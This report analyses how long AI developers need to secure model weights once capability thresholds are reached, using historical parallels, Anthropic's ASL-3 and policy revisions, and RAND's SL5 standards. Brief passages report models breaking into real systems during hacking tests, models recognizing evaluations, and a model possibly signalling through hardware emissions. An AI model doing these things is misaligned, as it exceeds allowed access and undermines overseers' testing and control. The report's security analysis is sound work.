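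The best-known theft from an American arms maker happened before the programme started. Hermann Lang, an inspector at the company that made the Norden bombsight, had given Germany the design for this bomb-aiming device by 1938. The FBI learned of this from a double agent and arrested Lang in 1941. Nothing the factory did after 1939 could recover the design, just as a developer cannot take back stolen model weights.

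### Ukraine's data evacuation in 2022

Ukraine had to protect its government's records from missiles and invading troops as well as from hackers. At the start of 2022, its laws effectively kept state data on servers inside the country. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in the June 2022 report *Defending Ukraine* that the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings a week before the invasion.

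On 17 February 2022, seven days before Russia invaded, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that opened the way for state data to move to commercial cloud services. On 9 March Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told Reuters that moving data abroad was a fallback plan and would need further legal changes. Officials had meanwhile been sending equipment and backups to safer parts of Ukraine. On 12 March the cabinet used its wartime powers to let ministries keep state data and backup copies in foreign data centres for as long as martial law lasted.

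The technical work had already begun. On the day of the invasion, Amazon's cloud division met Ukrainian officials in London to decide which records the country could least afford to lose, such as those showing who owned which land. Within days, Amazon was sending rugged storage devices about the size of a suitcase by way of Poland. Staff could fill a device in Ukraine and then take it to a data centre abroad. By the middle of 2022, Amazon said, it had helped to save 10 petabytes of data, or 10 million gigabytes, from 27 ministries as well as universities and companies. On an internet connection of one gigabit per second, that transfer would have taken

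10 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 80 million seconds,

or about two and a half years.

Smith wrote that Ukraine moved many of its central government's most important digital operations and data to the cloud within ten weeks. Amazon said that PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data from 3,500 servers in under 45 days. Smith's company and Amazon were both promoting their own services, and neither said what share of the state's data remained in Ukraine. Still, ten weeks is very fast compared with the years some US agencies spent just listing their systems.

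Ukraine could move this quickly because it had prepared more than the dates suggest. Its ministry for digital transformation, set up in 2019, had built online public services and worked with senior digital officials in other parts of the government. More than 90 of those officials took part in the move. Ukrainian engineers had also been dealing with Russian cyberattacks for years. Amazon and Microsoft already had large data centres elsewhere in Europe, so nobody had to build new ones.

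The priority list, the shipments and the cabinet's decision of 12 March were mostly improvised. Amazon and Microsoft provided their services free, so Ukraine avoided the usual contract negotiations. The legal delay would have been the easiest to avoid. Parliament could easily have changed the law a year earlier, and ministries could then have copied their records before the fighting began. As it was, a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the invasion.

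The evacuation made Ukraine's records harder to destroy, but it did little to prevent their theft or to protect the computers still in use. In December 2024 hackers knocked the justice ministry's registers offline, and the ministry needed weeks to restore them all. Backup copies are very useful against that sort of attack. But an AI developer mainly needs to prevent theft, and each additional copy of its weights is one more that it has to guard.

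### How AI hardening would differ

An AI developer should be able to harden its security faster than the Manhattan Project did, because its job is much smaller in some respects. It employs thousands of people and can limit access to the weights to a few hundred of them, while the Manhattan Project employed hundreds of thousands. It also doesn't need to move residents off their land. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and could cross a one-gigabit connection in under five hours, so a developer that already had a secure site with enough chips could move its weights there in a day.

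The small size of the weights helps a thief just as much. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and detailed information about the American bomb, but it didn't test a copy until four years after the first American test, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough computing power. The United States discovered Fuchs seven years late and still had a monopoly for part of that time. A developer would benefit much less from discovering a thief late, so it has to meet a higher standard before it can call its security finished, which takes longer.

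The Army also had the advantage of starting fresh. It put up the fences at Oak Ridge before most of the workers arrived, so few had looser habits to give up. Google and the National Security Agency had to change organizations that were already running, as an AI developer would. The developer could avoid part of this by housing its most dangerous model at a new, separate site and moving only a small team there, but only if it had prepared the site before the trigger.

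*Coercion* is harder to replace. The Army could draft a suspected spy and send him to the Arctic, and the government asked every newspaper and radio station in the country not to mention atomic energy. A company can dismiss an employee, who may then take what they know to a competitor. A government that took control of an AI project would have more of these powers. But the Army had them from the beginning and still needed 18 months to assemble its counterintelligence force, so a government would still need time to find and organize good investigators.

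War also made the Army less careful about whom it cleared. Groves wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", and he cleared people he had doubts about because he thought he was racing Germany. An organization willing to slow down could therefore protect itself better than the project did. An AI developer that believed a competitor was a few months behind would be tempted to make the same exceptions.

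Some of the Soviet sources were in place before most of the Army's measures existed. Hiskey was working for Soviet intelligence by early 1942, and Fuchs volunteered that year. Under harden on trigger, a foreign state could place people inside a developer during the years of ordinary security, and they would already have access when the trigger came. Further vetting might find some of them, but the Manhattan Project's 400,000 investigations did not stop Hall, Greenglass or Seborer from going to work at Los Alamos in 1944, although Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League the year before.

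## What AI developers have done when their own thresholds were reached

A few AI developers have come close enough to their own thresholds to strengthen their safeguards. These cases provide a short, direct record of how developers behave after a trigger, while wartime projects and government agencies offer only indirect evidence. Anthropic's record is the fullest because the company keeps old versions of its policy online and usually explains its changes.

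### What the companies promised

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the version in force in late May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. These safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2, the baseline, included defences against opportunistic theft of model weights, and ASL-3 was for sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

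OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet written its security standard for Critical models and committed to halting their development until it had.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends a RAND security level for each of its thresholds. The recommendations are meant for the whole industry, and Google says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

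| Policy | Capability | Security called for | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | Before training or release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Automating the work of top research teams | Security research and intensive monitoring, with SL4 recommended to the industry | No general duty to wait |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | OpenAI's standard for High models | Before release |
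| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A standard still to be written | Before further development |
| Google, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | About SL2 | Recommended, with a review before release |
| Google, September 2025 | Speeding up AI research, or automating it | About SL3, or SL4 for automation | Recommended, with a review before release or large-scale internal use |

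A rule that only has to be met by release leaves a gap, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training produces them. The developer may spend weeks or months testing the model and using it internally before releasing it.

Google's framework recommends security levels but doesn't report which ones Google has reached. In 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2. If that was right, a typical developer had about the security Google recommends at its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but was one or two levels short of what Google recommends for a model that speeds up or automates AI research.

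### What prompted Anthropic's move to ASL-3

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. The model was still well below the weapons threshold, but it had improved on some related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to its next top model, even if nobody had shown they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to learn from running them.

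The next top model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the weapons-related tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025.

The company therefore acted when it could no longer show that the model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same with models they released in 2025, adding safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices make biological weapons.

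A trigger of this kind goes off early, which adds to the warning time, and in this case it may have gone off very early. According to Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence nine months later that the risk was high, even after paying for a large randomized trial. Karnofsky, whose Carnegie paper had set out the case for if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the next rewrite of its policy, and gave his personal view of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

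### How long the preparation took

The time Anthropic needed depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Date | Months until activation |
|---|---|---|
| First policy defines ASL-3 | September 2023 | 20 |
| Anthropic publishes a list of planned ASL-3 controls | October 2024 | 7 |
| Anthropic decides to protect its next top model | After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025 | Less than 3 |

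The company-wide upgrade took longer than three months, because much of the work came earlier. When Anthropic published its list of security measures in October 2024, it said that many were already in place, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The list included approval by several people before anyone could access the weights, a block on unapproved software, fake model weights to lure intruders, and sweeps of the offices for listening devices.

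The federal smart cards also took years of groundwork followed by a short, intensive effort. The fairest estimate is probably seven months for a developer that already knows what it wants to install and 20 months for one that starts with only a definition. Both figures are for protection against criminals, which RAND's experts also considered much more achievable than protection against states.

### What was ready in May 2025

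Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Its technical report calls them new, while its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, says only that the approach involves that many. Much of the October list already existed, so the number is a poor guide to how much the company built for the activation.

Some of the controls were familiar. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to sign in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Company laptops ran only approved programs. Changes to the most sensitive code needed extra review and a digital signature.

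The most unusual control was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. It exploits the fact that weights are far larger than ordinary traffic. A model of 2 terabytes would cross a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. If the developer capped the flow at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds,

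or more than 18 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. But the model's answers to customers have to leave by some route too. At about 6,000 bytes for a thousand-word answer, a connection with that cap could carry only about 200 answers a second. These figures are invented, but they show why a busy company cannot simply set the limit very low.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected them to become tight enough over time to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, so they were not that tight when the standard took effect.

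Anthropic was also still working through exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Similar problems kept parts of Google on its old network for years. In its standard, Anthropic had expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and 5.2% did, counting "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design. Anthropic also mentioned practice attacks but gave no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the hardening was complete by a definition that requires passing a test.

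### The attackers left out, and the edit of 14 May

ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets with common techniques. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources, because the company expected the model to add little to what those attackers could already do. That reasoning is sensible for a model whose main danger is helping a novice make a weapon, but it is less reassuring about theft in general, because a state might want the weights for other purposes.

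The standard also did not have to protect against some of Anthropic's own staff. Until 14 May 2025, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On that day, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines them by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The change therefore excluded the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers threats from an organization's own insiders.

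Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky describes confusion inside the company about the aim. Some people thought it was to stop even skilled engineers with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others thought the standard was lower. He believes the company probably met the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data, the measure it had worked on hardest.

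As worded, the edit lowered the standard, and the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard to match the controls it had ready. Anthropic published the change, and its controls still made theft by an insider harder. But someone who read only that Anthropic had met ASL-3 would not know that the definition had changed the week before.

Anthropic had also dropped a second commitment, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company activated ASL-3 without a public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

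### Whether the threshold caused the hardening

Karnofsky thinks the policy prompted a concerted effort on security. Anthropic expanded its security team faster and paid more attention to protecting its model weights. He is well placed to know, but he helped design this kind of policy, so he has a reason to credit it. Painter's account of companies hiring security staff once a delay became possible supports Karnofsky's view.

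Karnofsky worries that by concentrating on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data, the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would protect it against more kinds of attack. A threshold that names a standard gives staff a target, but they may then focus more on meeting the standard than on improving security.

Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared at the next level. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could take a chance on ambitious projects that would probably fail,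 or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

He also felt that these stakes put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. This is a serious problem for harden on trigger, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold work for the company that would have to stop. A trigger seems to motivate a developer that can finish hardening within months. If hardening would take years, the developer has a strong reason to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, or to rewrite it.

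Test results leave developers room to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its first threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

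### How the policy changed

Anthropic's stated reasons for its main revisions are in the policy documents and in the company's history of them.

| Version | Relevant change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests, instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
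| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds for automating AI research instead of one | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 | Described as a minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations | One company cannot keep the overall risk low alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for AI research | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |

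Version 3.0 was by far the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations call for it at two thresholds, when a model could help expert teams make weapons far worse than past pandemics and when a model could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations by itself. For the first threshold, it plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses. For the second, its plan includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development.

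The company's main reason is that its rivals would not stop with it. If careful developers paused and careless ones continued, the least protected companies would set the pace. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives three further reasons: tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that the danger was real, the American government had moved slowly on AI safety, and RAND had written that SL5 was not currently possible.

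The argument about rivals partly holds for theft, because a spy who can take an equally good model from a less careful company gains little from attacking the careful one. But it hardly applies to the developer with the best model, whose weights are most worth stealing. Anthropic partly allows for this. It promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise would require a developer to delay if its closest competitor was three months behind and had weak safeguards.

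The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Karnofsky replies to this kind of criticism that rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out to be a poor use of its effort. He is right that this happened to some extent in the ASL-3 work. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a developer's plan to wait for a trigger if the developer can revise its promise as the trigger approaches.

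*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy, which then still included a promise to pause, scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors. The scores cover only written policies, so a developer with good security but a vague policy would score badly.

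Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and new kinds of weapons. An updated threshold is not necessarily weaker, but anyone whose plans depend on one has to keep checking for changes.

### Anthropic's plans up to July 2027

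Version 3.0 also introduced a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that Anthropic says may change. The largest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. These are the many small repairs that Karnofsky thought the company had neglected. When Anthropic last revised the roadmap, in October 2026, it added the physical security of its data centres, because it is now building its own. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for intruders, untrustworthy insiders and misbehaving models.

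In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If that happened between January and March, the main hardening effort would finish three to six months afterwards, even if it met its deadline. The company expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but the goals it names do not include the long list of repairs. Early 2027 is the earliest date it considers plausible, not a forecast, so the hardening may still be finished in time.

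Anthropic has already delayed its most ambitious security work, two experimental projects. It moved the deadline for their first phase from 15 May 2026 to 30 September so that the same people could work on the general repairs. One project tests what research would be like on a network with no outside connection. In May the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

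By October it had built a prototype and run real workloads on it to measure the likely loss of productivity. It had put less effort into physical security. It also planned to start running some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is useful preparation, because Google's experience suggests that finding out what will break takes much of the time. But a prototype for testing workloads is still far from a whole company working that way.

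The other project checks that a model's answers come from the weights that should have produced them, which would help reveal tampering. Anthropic now digitally signs all internal traffic that carries its models' output. The signatures have detected one rare, harmless fault.

### Incidents at AI developers

Bengio and colleagues reported that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only mildly encouraging, because RAND's experts thought that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret.

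Some security failures have come from the models. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A mistake in another company's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Most security plans are meant to keep outsiders from stealing the model. These cases suggest that a developer also has to secure its systems against the model and depends on its contractors to do the same.

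### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release of the company's latest model, with limits on employees' use of it. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, describes a delay of at least six weeks to training.

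Only a delay to training postpones the moment when there are new weights to steal. According to Amodei's essay, as Johnson quotes it, the company had previously delayed releasing some models until it could improve the filters that block misuse, and had limited employees' use of another while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer slowing down because its safeguards were not ready. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, though it had since said explicitly that it could still choose to. The company therefore seems to have acted more on its leaders' judgement than on a fixed trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing it enough to proceed safely and wants legislation to set the pace for everyone.

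Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is a reasonable time to improve filters and monitoring, which a company can largely do with its own engineers. Twitter needed twice as long to hand out security keys.

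## Expert estimates of the time to secure AI against state attackers

Six weeks would be far too little time to protect a model against the most capable states. No organization has publicly shown this level of protection (SL5) for a leading AI model, so estimates of how long it would take rely on expert judgement. They range from six months to several years. Much of the difference comes from the experts' assumptions about the starting point and the government's help.

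### The main estimates

RAND gave no schedule in 2024, but its descriptions of the security levels suggest which work is quick. A company can reach SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products and tightening their settings, and SL2 by thoroughly applying standard industry practice. SL4 needs special hardware, and some of the equipment for SL5 did not exist at the time. For example, RAND wanted a device that would store the weights and let AI programs use them only through a narrow interface, much as companies already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant modules.

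RAND said that some of the work for SL5 "may require years to implement", but didn't say which parts. Its interviewees included 14 senior staff at AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND used the interviews mainly to judge which attacks were feasible and what would stop them, so its remark about years is more an aside than a forecast.

In 2025, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a national sprint of two to three years. The White House would coordinate the military, intelligence and science agencies. The Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and the government would release anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share. Other agencies would design a vetting process for AI staff, which might require changes to employment law. The government would also study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilot sites,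 and then build full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo wants the agencies to work together in a sprint of two to three years, but he does not predict that a developer would have SL5 at the end. For new hardware, his minimum goal is level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a component has worked in realistic conditions but is not yet a product. A finished SL5 data centre could therefore easily take longer than the sprint.

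The shortest estimate for raising a developer's protection of its weights from SL3 to SL5 is about 12 months. Dean (2025) expects that a top-priority government effort could achieve this, in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of extremely fast AI progress. In the scenario, the American effort begins after China steals a leading model in early 2027. By then AI systems are becoming better than any human at hacking and defence, so the estimate assumes a great deal of help from AI.

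Dean also anonymously polled security professionals at workshops on AI security. There was some consensus that reaching SL5 would probably take more than six months, even if the government gave it the highest priority.

Dean defines success more precisely than RAND does. SL5 for weights means a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state attack that tries to take them within two months. This leaves a considerable risk over time. If a state made six separate attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

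1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The true figure could be lower, because a defence that stops one attempt may well stop the next.

Dean expects developers to need another three to six months, into 2028, to protect their know-how as well. A spy would need to steal only about 1 kilobyte of it a month, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. RAND later counted 44 ways to steal such know-how.

Fewer estimates exist for SL4. Dean's 12-month estimate for SL5 includes the time to reach SL4. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could reach SL4 within two years without pausing its research, but this does not contradict Dean's estimate, which assumed an all-out government effort.

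| Source | Time given | What the time covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | "Years" for some measures | Work needed for SL5 | Probable help from national security agencies |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years | Developing the tools for SL5 | A coordinated national programme |
| Dean, 2025 | About 12 months | Going from SL3 to SL5 | Top government priority and very capable AI |
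| Dean's workshop polls | More than six months | Reaching SL5 | Top government priority |
| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | By 2028 or 2029 | Having SL5 ready to switch on | Slow work starts now |
| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | Six months | Switching SL5 on | Preparation is finished |

RAND has since revised its 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that "can be built today with proven technologies". These sites would run finished models, so the revision does not cover the much larger centres where developers train them.

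The task force's six-month goal has also changed slightly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page that seems to be older, gives the goal as three to six months.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks for

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies contribute to its technical work. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. The draft adds to a general catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. The draft leaves out the quicker measures, so a developer that met all its requirements would still fall short of SL5.

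The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The model weights would sit in enclaves on that network that contain as little software as possible. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it. Staff would have to carry data too large to transfer under that limit between enclaves on encrypted drives.

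Limiting how much data can leave a site could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange training updates on physical drives once a day. To stay under the limit in normal use, a developer could send only a model's answers, without its written reasoning. The limit would not prevent the theft of a small enough model, which would need other protection.

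*The building.* Everything on the isolated network would be in rooms built to an adapted version of the government's ICD 705 rules. Racks holding the most sensitive models would also need their own shielding, which reduces stray radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10 billion in power.

The shielding is partly a precaution against the AI itself, since an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels. They also ask whether approval means much if the developer's own security chief grants it, as the draft allows.

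Each AI chip would have to hide the weights even from the computer that controls it, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and resist someone who opens it up. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip security is generally not designed to stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to develop the missing features.

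One possible shortcut is to fit a secure add-on processor to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one kind in under two years. They intended it for checking compliance with treaties, so it might not be strong enough for SL5. Another option, suggested in the draft standard, is to run only a few programs that the developer has proved cannot leak data. The developer could do this without the chip maker, but its own software would become more complicated.

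The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. Applicants would fill in a private version of the government's clearance form, and the company would check them again every 13 to 18 months. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues also have no settled way to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, which matters a great deal because the industry recruits worldwide.

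Training data, code and prompts from outside can carry hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model. The draft therefore calls for keeping all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But no known screening method works reliably against a skilled attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues say solving this problem will require research breakthroughs.

The draft does not give a separate lead time for each measure. The times in the table are rough and mostly come from similar work elsewhere, such as government clearances and secure buildings.

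| Measure, shortest lead time first | Rough lead time | Needs suppliers? | Needs government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people for work on the weights | Months | No | No |
| Strong staff vetting | About eight months per person for a Top Secret clearance | No | Probably |
| Secure rooms in an existing building | 12 to 18 months | Builders | Only for official approval |
| Isolated network that researchers can work on | Probably over a year | Makers of encryption equipment | Only for the strongest encryption equipment |
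| AI chips with the missing protections | Several years | Chip makers | Possibly, for trusted factories |
| Large new secure site | Four to six years | Builders and power companies | Only for official approval |
| Reliable screening of incoming data | Unknown | Researchers | No |

The order near the bottom is uncertain. The figure of four to six years is based on the construction of two headquarters for an American intelligence agency, and a developer in a hurry could probably build a data centre faster. But most of the slow items depend on someone outside the company, so a developer cannot speed them up just by reassigning its own engineers.

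### Switching SL5 on within six months

The draft's warning that developers cannot add these measures on short notice may seem to contradict the six-month goal. The two fit together because they cover different parts of the job. The developer builds the site, orders the chips and vets the staff years in advance. If it later decides that it needs SL5, it has only the last steps left, so

time from decision to SL5 = preparation still unfinished + 6 months.

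If the preparation takes 36 months, a developer that starts it only when it decides it needs SL5 would reach SL5 42 months later. A developer already 24 months into the preparation would need 18 months, and one that has finished it would need six. A developer with a year of warning would be in time only if it had no more than six months of preparation left.

The draft does not say what would happen during the six months. The developer would presumably move its weights and selected staff to the prepared site, disconnect it from outside networks, enforce the rules on signed code and test everything. Six months is plausible if researchers have already practised working under the new rules, but it looks optimistic otherwise, because Google needed years to find and fix the programs that its new network would break.

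The preparation also goes out of date. Staff need new checks, and a site full of secure chips loses much of its value once developers move on to the next generation. The developer could use the site for ordinary work in the meantime, but connecting it to the internet would give intruders a chance to get in before the weights arrived. Leaving the site unused would avoid that risk but keep very expensive chips idle.

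Building security into data centres from the start is better than upgrading ordinary ones later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. Developers are building many large data centres now, so they are already choosing whether to include these features, even if they have not decided on SL5.

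### Gaps in the standards for AI data centres

Developers have little official guidance on building a secure data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for training advanced AI. Many of them rely on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves the building. In a training centre, most traffic passes between chips inside the building, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools.

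Training also produces checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let work resume after a fault. A stolen checkpoint is a working copy of the model at that stage, yet existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough. The foundation also warns that an intruder who takes over the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely could spread through the whole cluster.

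NIST has begun to fill these gaps. In July 2026 it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and it took comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley Rein summarizes the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The threats it names include:

- tampering with the firmware, the built-in software that runs hardware
- weaknesses in AI chips
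- customers who share a data centre and attack one another
- interception of traffic between sites that train a model together
- hardware faults that corrupt data without anyone noticing
- insiders and attackers who use AI

Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, chips that protect data during processing, and human approval before a model goes into production. They leave out the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in a related project. Most of these are slow items in the SL5 draft. A developer that waits for NIST's advice on them will lose time it may need, while one that builds first may have to alter the building later. NIST's guidance is voluntary, though Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST standards became requirements for government contractors.

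### How far to trust the estimates

Where the estimates agree that SL5 needs years of work and government help, they should count as less than four independent opinions, because the experts behind them are a fairly small group. Nevo led the RAND study before proposing the sprint, and Dean took the security levels and attackers from RAND. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic and two former Google security chiefs, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, though those three don't necessarily agree with everything in either document.

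Some of these experts also benefit if developers feel they must hurry. Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, an AI security lab she founded, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The lab works directly with AI developers on security designs, so it is likely to get more work if they start early. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* gives the SL5 Task Force's goal as protection against state attacks by 2028, which is a target rather than a prediction.

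Developers may have the opposite interest, because nobody can reasonably expect them to promise SL5 if it is impossible or many years away. Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement when it dropped its general commitment to pause. People can therefore use a long estimate to argue either for starting early or for not committing at all.

None of these experts has a track record of forecasting SL5, because nobody has reached it yet. RAND's experts were roughly right about when one relevant technology would arrive. In 2024 they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which chips protect data while using it, was feasible in the near term, and two years later commercial chips offered it. But Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps that mattered for SL5.

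Dean's estimate of 12 months is the hardest to defend as a forecast for an ordinary developer. Dean assumes that the government acts quickly and that AI is better than any human at security, and does not break the estimate down into tasks. It is more useful as a guess at the fastest plausible time. The estimates of several years fit better with how long clearances, secure buildings and large upgrades have taken, although those records come mostly from organizations that are bigger and slower than an AI developer.

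### Whether a smaller site would be enough

All these estimates could be too high if a developer needs to protect only a finished model. Nevo's pilot sites would run models without training them, and he suggests using the sites as "emergency" shelters for a model that turns out, after training, to be dangerous. RAND's 2026 design serves a similar purpose. It divides the site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which physically restrict data to traveling in one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check that important components do what they should.

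A small site needs fewer chips and less building work, and fewer people have to enter it. Dean assumes that the share of an American developer's most trusted staff who secretly work for a foreign state peaks at 1%. If each person with access to the weights independently had a 1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among *n* such people would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
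|---|---|
| 200 | 87% |
| 50 | 39% |
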